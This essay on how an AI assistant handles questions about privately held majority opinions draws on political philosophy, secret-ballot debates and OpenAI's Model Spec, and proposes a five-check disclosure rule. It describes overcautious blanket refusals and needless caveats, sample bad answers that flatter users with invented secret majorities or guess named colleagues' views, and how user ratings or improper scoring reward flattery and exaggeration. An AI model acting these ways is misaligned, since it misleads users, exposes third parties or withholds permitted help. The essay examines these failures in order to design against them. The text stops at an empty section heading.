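The philosopher Thomas Nagel defends reticence in his essay "Concealment and Exposure". He argues that people could hardly live together if they said everything they thought, and that ordinary politeness isn't dishonest because everyone knows the conventions. A guest who praises a dull dinner deceives nobody. Nagel also separates what people know from what they openly acknowledge. Two colleagues may both know that they dislike each other and still work together for years, but once one of them says it, they have to deal with it. Gardner, reviewing Nagel's book *Concealment and Exposure and Other Essays*, writes that Nagel wants liberals to leave people's private attitudes alone and concentrate on how people must treat one another.

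A survey doesn't reveal any individual's opinion, but it can force people to discuss a subject publicly. If the evening news reports the 60%, managers have to respond and workers have to say where they stand. Nagel's argument therefore counts against campaigns and against much volunteering of survey results. It has much less force against an answer in a private chat, because nobody else has to react to it.

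The argument also doesn't fully cover pluralistic ignorance. Nagel can call reticence harmless because it fools nobody, but it does fool the employee, who takes her colleagues' praise at face value. Nagel accepts, as Gardner notes, that people have used appeals to privacy to hide serious abuses.

Loury mostly criticises self-censorship, but his theory also explains what a group might gain from it. Listeners can't check every argument, so they reasonably give more weight to speakers who share their aims. If, as Loury assumes, the people most committed to a group usually care most about staying in good standing with it, then those who risk offending it are disproportionately people who don't share its values.

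In a hypothetical firm of 100 people, 80 are committed to the firm and 20 are indifferent to it. Thirty of the committed people dislike an office rule, and so do all 20 of the indifferent ones. Because critics lose their colleagues' trust, only 2 of the 30 committed critics speak up, compared with 10 of the 20 indifferent ones.

| | Committed to the firm | Indifferent to the firm | Share who are indifferent |
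|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who dislikes the rule | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| Those who say so | 2 | 10 | 83% |

Colleagues who suspect that critics don't care about the firm are right about most of the critics they hear, and their suspicion keeps the other 28 committed critics quiet. But the convention gives the firm an easy way to spot people who don't share its aims, and Loury leaves open when such restraint does more good than harm.

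But this also means the firm loses whatever those 28 people know about the rule. An anonymous survey that asked about both the rule and commitment to the firm could show that most critics are loyal, without exposing any of them. In the 2026 lecture, Loury recommends protected channels for dissent, including anonymity. His theory gives an assistant little reason to refuse to answer when asked, but it does suggest a problem with volunteering. If an assistant brings up criticism unasked, users may wonder whose side it is on, as they would with an outspoken colleague.

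Another argument for restraint is that some insincere norms protect people. Festenstein's *Self-Censorship for Democrats* (2018) gives the example of a racist who keeps his opinions to himself because he fears the consequences, which makes it easier for others to take part in public life as equals. Festenstein uses "self-censorship" only for silence that a power relationship explains, not for ordinary tact. He thinks even this kind of silence can be tolerable, but only where nothing better is available to counter the inequality.

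The political theorist Jon Elster makes the bolder claim that people who have to defend their proposals in terms of the common good may eventually come to mean it. He calls this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". The third Princeton study is mild evidence that pretended attitudes can become real, because the men in it drifted towards a norm they had at first only imagined. Festenstein doubts that the change would last once the pressure was gone. The Pittsburgh experiment gives this doubt some support, because news of a local Trump win made people more willing to support an anti-immigration group publicly.

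The reply is that silence also hides the extent of a prejudice from people who want to reduce it. *Dilemmas of Political Correctness* argues that speech norms meant to protect vulnerable groups also filter public discussion, and may defeat their supporters' aims. A city council that thinks prejudice is rare might stop checking whether landlords discriminate. Still, the argument for restraint applies to answering as well as volunteering, because a landlord who learns in a private chat that most people share his prejudice can act on it right away.

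### Whether silence is neutral

In a passage quoted in Lee's *Bok*, the philosopher Sissela Bok holds that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. She defines keeping a secret as intentionally blocking information from reaching someone. By this definition, an assistant that helps the employee with a spreadsheet and never mentions the survey isn't keeping a secret, unless its developer has told it to avoid the subject. If the employee asks about the survey, an assistant that openly declines to discuss it is keeping a secret, though she can look elsewhere, while one that claims no survey exists is lying.

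A partial answer can do more damage than a refusal. In the earlier example about training data, 70% of office workers opposed attendance rules, but only 23% of posts expressed opposition. Suppose the employee asks what office workers think, and the assistant has both figures but summarises only the posts. It has said nothing false, but she will be more confident in her mistake than before she asked.

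One way to judge silence is therefore to ask whether the user ends the conversation with a less accurate idea of other people's opinions than she had before. Helping with a spreadsheet passes this test, but writing a speech that opens "We all love the new rule" fails it if the assistant has good evidence that this is false. In that case the assistant has a reason to volunteer the evidence, because staying silent would help spread the error.

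Refusing to answer can also reveal the answer. If an assistant shares hidden opinions that are pleasant and declines to discuss ugly ones, its users will soon learn that a refusal means the opinion is ugly. A developer that wants to withhold some results would have to choose the subjects before looking at the results.

### Secret ballots and banned polls

Election officials publish the totals but keep each person's vote secret, so people on the losing side learn how many others disagree with them but not which of their neighbours do. This is the clearest precedent for an assistant that answers questions about large groups but refuses to guess about individuals.

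In *Unveiling the Vote*, a 1990 article, Brennan and Pettit dispute that secrecy improves the result. They argue that one vote in a large electorate almost never decides anything, so people can vote out of whim, prejudice or malice without consequences for themselves. If a voter's friends might see his choice, he would want to be able to defend it with a better reason than that it suits him. They suggest letting several people into the polling station at once and having each walk to the booth for their chosen candidate, with no record of who went where.

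Mill had come to a similar view by about 1860, around the time he published *On Liberty*. He thought voters' selfishness had become a greater danger than coercion by landlords and employers. His two positions are hard to reconcile completely, since open voting puts people under the social pressure he had warned about in that book.

Brennan and Pettit challenge the idea that private opinion is more authentic than expressed opinion. An office worker might dislike having to come in because he enjoys sleeping late, but defend the rule in meetings because he can see that new staff learn faster with colleagues nearby. The view he gives in public may be the one he has thought about more. So if 60% of workers privately dislike a rule, it doesn't follow that the rule is bad, or even that most of them would vote to abolish it after discussing it. An assistant should take this into account when describing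 the figure, but it isn't a reason to hide the figure from someone who asks.

Manin, in *Open Voting in General Elections*, replies that open votes would not really be open to "the public", because hardly anyone would look up a stranger's vote. Those who did would be relatives, colleagues and neighbours, who are no less selfish or malicious than the voter, and candidates who could reward or punish him. The rich and powerful would gain the most influence. Similarly, in an office, the person most interested in each worker's opinion is often the manager who sets that worker's pay.

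Brennan and Pettit accept secrecy as a second best where intimidation is a real danger, as they thought it was in Northern Ireland. They expect social pressure to be healthy when it comes from many directions, a condition that a team with one boss doesn't meet. *Against the secret ballot* (2013) proposes a modified form of open voting and calls secrecy "only second-best at best", but it concedes that shame, which is central to the case for openness, also creates new problems.

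Vermeule (2015) suggests in *Open-Secret Voting* that a group vote both openly and secretly, so that it can get a second opinion from itself. If the employee's team voted 19 to 1 for the office rule by a show of hands, then 12 to 8 against it on folded slips, everyone would learn that at least eleven people had voted differently in secret. The first vote could be a straw poll, which Vermeule describes as tentative and non-binding. The employee would learn far more about her team from the two votes than an assistant could tell her.

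Democracies also withhold some totals temporarily. Italy bans the publication of polls in the 15 days before a vote. France banned it for a week until 2002, and now bans it only on election day and the day before. Supporters of such bans worry that voters will follow the apparent winner, or that a misleading poll will appear too late to correct. Canada's Supreme Court rejected a three-day ban in *Thomson Newspapers v. Canada* (1998). The majority thought voters could judge polls for themselves, and that the government could have required pollsters to publish their methods instead.

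A team about to vote on the office rule has some reason to wait until afterwards to hear an estimate of the result, because the estimate could lead members to copy others instead of deciding independently. If eleven people each have a 60% chance of judging a question correctly and decide independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time, but only 60% of the time if ten of them copy the first.

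But poll bans are a weak precedent for lasting silence. They end within days, apply to every party's results, and are followed by an official count. An assistant that withheld hidden opinions would do so indefinitely, usually with no count to follow. Bans also let parties and banks commission private polls, so insiders know more than voters. The bans support at most a short delay that treats all sides alike. That delay would have to cover answering as well as volunteering, because an assistant that gives a banned poll to a million people who ask has effectively published it.

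### A custom most people think unjust

Imagine a region where families leave land only to their sons. In an anonymous survey, 65% of adults call the custom unjust, but on average they guess that only 25% of adults think so. A father asks an assistant what people would think of him if he left half his land to his daughter.

All the arguments for disclosure support answering him. The arguments for restraint are weak here, because sharing the figure exposes nobody, the silence in the region misleads him, and the custom doesn't protect a vulnerable group. The assistant should add that his village may differ from the region.

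If the father asks for a will that leaves everything to his sons and explains that the neighbours would despise him otherwise, the assistant has good reason to volunteer the survey, because his stated reason may be false. If he asks only how many witnesses a will needs, he has given no sign that other people's opinions matter to him. But his daughter has the most to lose and isn't part of the conversation, which is a serious argument for saying more. Still, an assistant that spoke up for every absent person would comment on a large share of its users' decisions, and this one hasn't heard why the father is dividing his land this way.

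A foreign company should not use its assistant to campaign against the custom, because the researchers, local newspapers and women's groups can publicise the survey themselves, and people in the region can argue with them more easily. A campaign built on the 65% would also rest on the wrong fact, since the custom would be just as unjust if only 30% of people thought so. In a neighbouring region where only 30% did, the same campaign would have to report that most people approve of the custom.

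### A prejudice most people hide

Imagine a town where almost everyone says in public that they would welcome neighbours from an ethnic minority, but 60% privately say they would not. A mother from that minority asks about local attitudes because she may move there. A landlord asks the same question because he wants to turn such families away and wonders whether anyone would mind.

Festenstein's argument is at its strongest here, but it doesn't clearly justify refusing to answer. The assistant often can't tell the two users apart, and silence would probably harm the mother more, because she might learn the truth only after signing a lease. The assistant can give both of them the figure and explain that it describes attitudes, which don't always predict behaviour. If discrimination in housing is illegal, it can tell them that too. It shouldn't suggest to the landlord that being in a majority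 gives him permission.

An assistant would need to word its account of people's private views carefully. In 1988, Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, gave a speech on the fiftieth anniversary of Kristallnacht, the Nazi pogrom against German Jews. He described what many ordinary Germans had thought of Hitler and of Jews, partly in their own voice. Loury reports that nobody accused Jenninger of antisemitism and that nearly all reviewers of the speech found nothing untrue in it, but he still had to resign. Listeners couldn't easily separate his account of the prejudice from an expression of it. An assistant that reports a prejudice in the voice of those who hold it could be misunderstood in the same way.

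Volunteering the figure is much harder to defend. Someone who asks about the town's bus routes doesn't need it, and telling him might make him more willing to voice a prejudice he now hides. The difficult case is a mother who mentions her background and asks only whether the town is a good place to raise children. The figure is relevant to her decision, but she may not want to hear it from a machine when she hasn't asked about it. The assistant could let her choose by asking whether she wants to know about local attitudes.

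A campaign would let everyone who shares the prejudice know that they are in the majority. The argument that councils need to know how common prejudice is doesn't require a campaign, because researchers can report the figure to the people responsible for preventing discrimination.

### A dictatorship that punishes dissent

In the last case, researchers abroad have published a survey suggesting that 60% of a country's people privately oppose its ruler, and the police arrest anyone who says so. Václav Havel, the Czech dissident whom Loury quotes at length, argued that such a system depends on ordinary people acting as if they believed in it. A dissident who refuses to pretend shows everyone else that they are pretending. Kuran's argument also supports speaking openly. Silence is harder to call neutral here than in the other cases, because the state has already closed the newspapers that could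 have reported the survey.

A citizen who asks what others think therefore has a strong claim to an answer. The assistant should say how uncertain surveys of private opinion are, as the Russian ones showed. It should also warn the user that other opponents may not act and that the conversation may not be private. It shouldn't break the figure down by town or religion, because the police could use the breakdown too.

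Volunteering the same figure could endanger someone who never asked for it. If a student wants help with an essay on the country's rivers and the assistant adds that most citizens oppose the ruler, a policeman who searches her phone will find that sentence. She had no chance to weigh that risk. Even when the figure is relevant to her work, the assistant would do better to ask first whether she wants it, in words that wouldn't incriminate her.

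A campaign is most justified here, but it could also do the most harm. If the 60% figure is correct and everyone learns it at once, people may find the courage to act together. If it is wrong, or if most people who share the view stay home, the few who protest will face the police alone. Dissidents inside the country sometimes choose to take that risk themselves, but a company abroad would be imposing it on them while its own staff were safe from arrest.

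## Writing the rule for an assistant

Whether an assistant should mention a survey depends on who asked, why, and who could get hurt, and the assistant has to decide within seconds. A developer that wants consistent decisions has to write instructions in advance. Many of these go into a *behaviour specification*, a written statement of how the developer's model should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. It covers much more than hidden opinion, but several of its rules bear on what an assistant should tell the employee.

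### What OpenAI's Model Spec settles

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new Spec is built around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

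Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new Model Spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The basic prohibitions are the same, and the order of authority among instructions is essentially the same. OpenAI's October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) is therefore still a reasonable guide to the company's approach, though individual rules may have changed since.

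In that version, each rule had a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI could override a "root" rule. Users could change a "user-level" default with an explicit instruction, and so could *operators*, the businesses that build products on a model (OpenAI calls them "developers"). Even a hint in the conversation could override a "guideline".

The 2025 rules were fairly clear about how the model should answer a user who asks what a country's office workers really think. It was to rely on evidence from reliable sources and never avoid a topic only because it was sensitive. OpenAI called refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", because refusing implicitly endorses the accepted story. An assistant with a sound survey should therefore report the result, even if it embarrasses someone.

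The rules also covered flattery. If a user stated his view while asking a factual question, the model was not to change the facts to suit him. For example, it should give a user the same percentage whether he hopes or fears that most people secretly agree with him.

The model was never to steer users towards an agenda of its own, and OpenAI counted selective emphasis and hiding relevant facts as steering. A root rule also prohibited content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. OpenAI allowed persuasion aimed at a broad audience, so the model could write a general speech for a candidate but not a letter that played on a neighbour's insecurities.

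The ban on targeted manipulation depends on the audience, not on whether the content is true. It wouldn't stop a speech to the whole country that invents a hidden majority, because the speech targets nobody in particular. The rule against lying did cover misleading third parties, but only as a user-level default. A false claim about what everyone secretly thinks can do as much damage as a tailored message, and the 2025 rules seem to have protected people from it less firmly.

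### Where the rules conflict or leave gaps

Privacy was a root rule too. The model was not to respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it was somewhere online. But OpenAI illustrated the rule mostly with phone numbers, home addresses and similar records. The employee who asks whether her colleague means his praise wants the assistant to produce new information about him rather than find a record.

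She might also paste in his messages. Another root rule allowed the model to summarise, classify or otherwise analyse user-supplied material, even if it contained personal data. OpenAI's example was extracting names and phone numbers from an alumni directory. The model was supposed to use only that material, so it could copy out a colleague's complaint about train fares. Inferring from the complaint that he hates the office rule goes beyond the material, but someone could describe the task as "classifying his messages by attitude". According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version puts more emphasis at the root level on preventing private personal information from being exposed. That strengthens the case for refusing, but a developer would do better to mention inferred opinions explicitly.

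The rule on balance has a subtler problem. Under the 2025 version, the model was supposed to give each perspective on a subject attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". When a majority is hidden, people misjudge the level of acceptance. In the earlier example about training data, a model that judged acceptance from the posts would give the view of the 70% of workers who opposed attendance rules about a quarter of its attention, while appearing to follow the rule.

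The rules were also unclear about when an assistant should volunteer information. OpenAI's definition of lying included deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Read broadly, this would require the assistant to mention the survey to anyone who seemed wrong about office workers. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats it as a violation to begin with ethical questions when a user asks for a tobacco company's business plan. A user who wants an email praising the office rule might find an unrequested mention of the survey just as intrusive.

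The 2026 version helps a little. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and to raise these when appropriate. OpenAI also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgement for theirs. So the assistant could tell the employee about the survey before writing an email that depends on a mistake, then write it anyway if she still wants it.

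The 2025 version told the model to express uncertainty in ordinary phrases such as "I think" and to avoid giving its own uncertainty as percentages or confidence intervals unless somebody asked. This could discourage an assistant from giving a survey's margin of error, which it ought to report. The margin is a property of the survey, so the assistant can report that a poll has a margin of 3 points and still follow the instruction.

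OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes: a confident right answer was best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't say how much worse one outcome is than the next, but that determines when to guess. Let *g* be the benefit of a hedged right answer compared with no answer, *l* the harm of a hedged wrong one, and *p* the probability of being right. Guessing is worthwhile if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*, which means

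p > l / (g + l)

Suppose a wrong guess about the colleague does four times as much harm as a right guess does good. The assistant should then share its guess only if it is more than 80% sure. If it knew only the team's total, it would be 60% sure, so it should stay silent.

The harm would fall mostly on the colleague. The 2025 guidance on uncertainty mentioned consequences for the user, which would leave him out. The value of care in the new version includes other people, since, according to Newsroom America, it means attending to the circumstances of those affected.

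### Rules from other companies

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's Model Spec, which consists mainly of principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A model with good character might decline to guess at a colleague's loyalty even in a situation its developer never thought of. But outsiders would find it harder to predict what the model will do, or to show afterwards that it did something wrong. OpenAI defends written rules partly because a public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature".

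Microsoft published a rulebook for its own AI in September 2026, as Constantin notes. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* also sets rules for customers, requiring businesses that build on its AI services to put strong technical controls on their applications' inputs and outputs. This puts a duty on firms that often have information missing from the model's conversation with an employee, such as who can read the logs and whether the staff agreed to have their messages analysed.

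### A candidate rule

The following rule is an illustration, not any company's policy. It is meant to fill the gaps above, and an assistant would apply its five checks in order.

1. Is the question about one person, a small group or a population? The assistant doesn't estimate what a named person privately thinks. It doesn't estimate opinion in a group of up to about 100 people either, although it can repeat the result of an anonymous vote that the whole group has already seen. For anything larger, it goes on to the next check.
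2. Is the evidence measured, inferred or guessed? If a survey measured the opinion, the assistant gives the figure and its source. If the assistant is inferring it from related surveys or from what people write, it says so, and gives a direction or a wide range instead of an exact percentage. If it has neither, it says that it doesn't know.
3. Did the user ask? If so, the assistant answers. If not, it mentions the evidence only when the user has given other people's opinions as a reason for a decision, or wants a text that would repeat a false claim about them. One sentence is usually enough.
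4. Could the answer expose anyone, including the user? If so, the assistant leaves out breakdowns by town, workplace or religion, and warns the user if a record of the conversation could be dangerous. If the user hasn't asked for the information, it first asks whether she wants it.
5. Would the assistant give the same answer if the politics were reversed? It imagines the same evidence with the two sides swapped, and removes any difference in wording, caveats or willingness to speak that the evidence doesn't justify.

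The limit of 100 people is arbitrary. It matches the village that Anthropic's researchers treated as small enough to identify, but revealing private opinions is more dangerous in a firm of 120 people that fires its critics than in a swimming club of 60. A fixed number is still useful because the assistant can apply it consistently, and the fourth check can catch cases like the firm.

The first check should also produce the same refusal whatever the assistant suspects, because a selective refusal would amount to an accusation. OpenAI gave a similar example in the 2025 version. A user asked whether the model's confidential instructions contained a certain word, and the model declined to say. It would have declined even if the word hadn't been there, so the user couldn't tell whether it was.

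As an example of the fifth check, suppose a survey finds that 60% of a country privately wants less immigration, and the assistant adds that such views can come from misinformation. If it would leave this out when 60% privately wanted more immigration, the caveat reflects its politics, and the assistant should either drop it or include it in both cases. The check doesn't require the assistant to mention equal numbers of hidden majorities on the left and the right, since there may not be equal numbers. It also allows differences when the facts call for them. For example, a figure showing that a town is hostile to a minority might need a note about housing law that wouldn't be needed if the figure showed the town welcomed them.

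Some people will doubt that five checks are better than good judgement. OpenAI concedes that some policies make up for limits in a model's intelligence, and that this matters less as models improve. But it points out that intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make. A very intelligent model could still weigh the employee's curiosity against her colleague's privacy differently than either of them would.

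### What a good answer contains

A full answer about a population gives both the share of people who privately hold a view and people's estimate of that share. The assistant needs both figures before it can call a majority hidden. Surveys often ask only for people's own opinions. From such a survey, the assistant can report that 60% dislike attendance rules, but not that this would surprise anyone.

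The answer also gives the date, because a hidden majority can become public or disappear. It names the population, so that readers don't take a figure about married men under 35 as one about the whole country. And it describes the method, since a direct question may miss people who are afraid, and a list experiment tends to undercount.

The uncertainty sometimes changes the conclusion. If a list experiment estimates opposition to a law at 55% with a margin of error of 9 points, the true figure could plausibly be between 46% and 64%, so the assistant should say "about half" rather than "most".

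Finally, the assistant reminds the user that a popular view can be wrong. This matters most when she is deciding what to believe, and less when she only wants to know how her neighbours will react. Including all of this every time would make the number hard to find, so a short answer can leave out the method until she asks. Every answer should state the population, the date and whether anyone measured the opinion.

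### Four questions with good and bad answers

OpenAI illustrates many of its rules with pairs of short answers, one that follows the rule and one that breaks it, usually in cases where the line is hard to draw. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version are too easy to teach a model how to handle hard cases. The four questions below are invented, but the figures for Argentina and Russia are real.

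#### A national norm with survey data

A user in Argentina asks whether ordinary people there would give up money for the climate, or whether only activists care. A good answer would draw on the 125-country survey that Powdthavee and Geiger used: "Probably more people would than most Argentinians expect. In a survey from 2021 and 2022, about 62% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but the average guess was that only 38% would. People who say they would pay may not do it, and opinions may have changed since. The figure also doesn't show whether paying would be a good idea."

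A bad answer would be, "Yes, a silent majority of Argentinians is ready to pay for climate action but afraid to admit it." This leaves out the date and presents a survey response as a commitment. The claim about fear is also unsupported, because a gap between 62% and 38% doesn't show that anyone is afraid.

#### A user who wants support for a fringe view

The man who wants companies to cut the pay of anyone who works from home asks the assistant to confirm that most people secretly agree. Suppose the 5% figure comes from a recent anonymous poll of office workers. A good answer would be: "It doesn't look like it. About 5% of office workers agreed in an anonymous poll this year. Some people may have hidden their view, but the poll would have to be wrong by more than 45 points for most of them to agree with you. You could still be right about the policy, and I can help you make the case for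 it."

In the familiar bad answer, the assistant tells him that many people agree but don't dare to say so. In another, it gives him the 5% figure and then an unrequested lecture on how unfair his idea is. The 2025 version of the Model Spec generally told the model to help users argue for positions from across the spectrum of opinion, so the offer at the end of the good answer fits OpenAI's rules. To apply the fifth check, the developer could imagine a woman who wants companies to *raise* the pay of people who work from home and also has the support of 5% of office workers. She should get the same answer with the policy changed.

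#### A manager who asks about a team of eight

A manager asks the company's assistant, which can search staff messages, what his team of eight really thinks of the office rule. A good answer would be: "I don't know, and I won't try to work it out from their messages. You could ask someone outside the team to run an anonymous survey across several teams and share the results with everyone. You could also ask your team what would make the rule easier to live with, which they can answer without saying whether they like it."

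The answer suggests several teams because eight people are too few to stay anonymous. It doesn't give the manager a national figure, because that would hardly help him. If 60% of the country's office workers disliked attendance rules, there would be only a 59% chance that at least five of eight workers chosen at random did, and a real team isn't a random sample.

The worst answer would be "About six of them seem unhappy, especially Priya and Tom." Even if it were right, it would reveal opinions that Priya and Tom never agreed to share with the manager. "I can't discuss employees' opinions" is also a poor answer. It protects the team, but it leaves the manager with no better way to find out what they think than reading the messages himself.

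The assistant doesn't need to ask the manager why he wants to know. In 2025 OpenAI told its model never to question users about their intentions to decide whether to refuse. That makes sense here because a manager who was looking for critics to punish would be very unlikely to admit it.

#### A citizen of a repressive state

Suppose a woman in Russia who opposes the war in Ukraine asks an assistant whether most Russians secretly agree with her. Before answering, the assistant should warn her that other people might be able to read the conversation and ask whether she wants to go on. A warning after the answer would come too late, because the answer would already be on her phone.

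If she does, a good answer would be: "Probably not most people. When an independent pollster asked directly in February 2026, 72% expressed support for the war. In 2022, researchers found 71% support when they asked directly and 61% when they used a method that hides each person's answer. Part of that gap may come from the method, and the respondents were younger and more urban than the country. So a large minority probably doesn't support the war, but that isn't the same as opposing it, and I can't tell you how many would say so openly. None of this shows whether the war is right."

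This answer may disappoint her, and an assistant designed to encourage her might instead tell her, "Most Russians secretly oppose the war, and they're only waiting for someone to speak first." The surveys don't support this, and she could go to prison for acting on it. Giving her the 72% alone would mislead her in the other direction, by presenting what people say to a pollster as what they privately think.

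The government might also ban such answers. In the 2025 version, OpenAI required the model to tell users when local law made it leave something out, and to name the type of information and the reason without revealing the content. This is better than pretending that no survey exists. But the notice keeps the result hidden only if the law covers all polls about the war. If the government banned only unfavourable polls, the notice would reveal that the result was unfavourable. That would be useful to the woman, but the government would probably object to the notice too.

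### Instructions from operators

Many people will ask these questions in a product that another business has built on the model. Under the 2025 version of the Model Spec, these businesses, called operators, had a lot of freedom. An operator could tell the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that users might not know about the instruction. The rules for ChatGPT were stricter. Customisation by third parties was not supposed to introduce biases or omissions that could keep ChatGPT users from forming informed opinions. OpenAI has also promised not to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

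The employee's firm could therefore have more power over its own assistant than it would over ChatGPT. The candidate rule would let an operator limit which subjects the assistant discusses, but not make it misrepresent them. A firm could tell its assistant not to discuss opinions about work, provided the assistant told users it couldn't help with this so that they could look elsewhere, but it couldn't tell the assistant to cite only surveys in which staff say they enjoy the office.

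An operator also couldn't switch off the first check. Suppose a company sells software that scans staff messages and scores each employee's loyalty. The employees would bear all the risk, and they aren't the ones giving the instructions. So the ban on estimating a named person's private opinion should be a rule that neither operators nor users can change, like the root rules in the Model Spec. The ban should hold even if the company argues that its customers own the messages and that classifying a customer's own material is an ordinary task. The rest could mostly be defaults. A polling company might reasonably want its assistant to give exact percentages for inferred opinions, if it labelled them as estimates.

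Anonymous surveys are different, because the staff choose to take part. An operator could have the assistant report the survey results for groups above a minimum size. The assistant often can't tell whether a survey was really anonymous, so the operator would have to take responsibility for that, much as Microsoft's customers are responsible for the controls on their applications.

### The cost of too much caution

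Having the assistant refuse every question about what people secretly think would be simpler, but it would withhold many harmless answers. Suppose 1,000 users ask such questions, 950 about countries or other large groups and 50 about colleagues. The first check already stops the 50 guesses about colleagues, so a blanket refusal would only add refusals for the other 950 users, nearly all of whom could have had an answer without exposing anybody.

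When an assistant withholds survey results about what people privately think, those who can't ask anyone else lose the most. Consider a father who wonders whether his neighbours would despise him for leaving land to his daughter. If his friends talked freely he could ask them, but nobody discusses the custom. If the assistant won't tell him about a survey either, he will probably go on believing that he is nearly alone in his view.

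Users who are refused an answer can also go to a less careful assistant. A man who is told only "I can't speculate about private opinions" may find a chatbot that falsely tells him most people agree with him, when the first assistant could have told him that 5% do. In its 2025 examples, OpenAI treated needless refusals as violations in their own right, including a refusal to give out the phone number of a mayor's office on privacy grounds.

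A cautious assistant can also add too many caveats. Ending every answer with a line such as "surveys can be wrong" would probably have as little effect as the general warning about bias did in the ChatGPT experiment. A specific caveat would help the user more, such as that the survey is four years old or that it left out people over 35.

The candidate rule also disadvantages some people, including the employee. Even if twelve of her nineteen colleagues agreed with her and their messages made this fairly obvious, the assistant wouldn't estimate the number for her. It could give her the national figure, warn her not to read too much into it, and help her write a proposal for an anonymous vote. If her manager turns the proposal down, she won't find out how many of her colleagues agree with her.

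## Training the behaviour and auditing it

A developer that adopts the candidate rule still has to train a model to follow it. OpenAI calls its Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and leaves out how it trains models on each rule, but the general method is public. Developers show a model example answers, grade its attempts against the rule, and use reinforcement learning to make the better attempts more likely.

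### How a rule becomes behaviour

People, or another model, first write good replies to many questions, such as the manager's question about his team of eight. The developer then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that each word of a good reply becomes a little more likely. The model picks up the style of the replies quickly, so if every example cites a survey and its date, the model may learn to do the same even when it has no survey to cite. The examples should include many questions whose right answer is "I don't know", and any survey they cite should appear earlier in the conversation, as it would after a web search.

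Nobody can write an example for every question, so the developer has the model answer new questions and a grader score the answers. The grader is usually another model with a copy of the rule. For questions about hidden opinion, it also needs the survey data, because an answer of 30% can sound as careful as an answer of 60%. The scores have to reflect which parts of the rule are absolute. If guessing what a named colleague thinks lost an answer only two points out of ten, a detailed guess might still score higher than a clumsy refusal, so the grader should give any such guess zero.

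Reinforcement learning uses these scores to change the model. In one common version, the model answers the same question several times. Suppose four answers score 9, 6, 3 and 2, for an average of 5. Training makes the first answer much more likely, the second slightly more likely and the other two less likely. Over many questions, the model starts giving high-scoring answers more often, even to questions that nobody wrote an example for.

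Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes character training, which rewards Claude for answers that reflect a set of values and traits. One aim is equal treatment of political viewpoints. Anthropic reinforces that aim in its system prompt, the instructions its own app adds to every conversation. A business that builds a product on Claude can write a different prompt, so protection for people outside the conversation should depend on training as far as possible.

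OpenAI gives several reasons why its models still break its rules. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something else, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reason. For example, a model that refuses to guess what colleagues privately think may have learned to refuse any question containing the word "colleagues". It would then refuse even to repeat the result of an anonymous vote that the whole team had seen. Developers can catch this only by testing harmless questions that resemble the forbidden ones.

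### Why users' ratings would reward flattery

It would be cheaper to skip the grader and ask users whether they liked the answer, but this would train an assistant to invent hidden majorities. Suppose 1,000 users each ask whether most people secretly agree with them, and 200 of them are right to think so. Users give a thumbs-up to 90% of the answers that say yes and 50% of those that say no. An honest assistant would get

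200 × 0.9 + 800 × 0.5 = 580

thumbs-up. An assistant that said yes to everyone would get 900 and mislead 800 people.

Later ratings wouldn't fix this, because users can rarely check a claim about what others secretly think.

A developer can keep the ratings and subtract a penalty for each false claim. If the penalty equals *c* thumbs-up, the flattering assistant gets 900 − 800*c*, which is less than 580 only if *c* is above 0.4. If the grader catches only half of the false claims, *c* must be above 0.8. If the penalty is too small, or the grader lacks the real figures, flattery would still score higher.

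### Scoring an estimate

Most answers about hidden opinion contain a percentage, so the grader needs a way to score it without rewarding exaggeration. A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best expected score when he reports the probability he believes. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known example in 1950 for weather forecasts.

To use the Brier score on an opinion estimate, a developer can pick a survey respondent at random and record 1 if she dislikes attendance rules and 0 if she doesn't. The score is the squared difference between this number and the estimate *q*, so lower is better. If π is the true share of people who dislike the rules, the expected score is

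π(1 − q)² + (1 − π)q² = (q − π)² + π(1 − π)

The last term doesn't depend on the estimate, so the expected score is lowest when *q* equals π. For a true share of 60%, the table compares this rule with one that uses the plain difference instead of its square.

| Estimate | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 95% | 0.36 | 0.41 |
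| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the developer scores the estimate by its plain difference from one person's answer at a time, an estimate of 100% gets the best score for any majority view. A model trained on this score would learn to describe every majority as unanimous. Comparing the estimate with the survey's overall percentage would avoid the problem.

The developer should also score the assistant's estimate of what people think others believe. Otherwise the assistant may report people's own opinions accurately and still be wrong about which results would surprise them.

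No scoring rule can correct for people hiding their views in the survey. If 60% of workers dislike attendance rules but only 50% admit it to a pollster, a model scored against the survey gets its best score by answering 50%.

### Training on survey results

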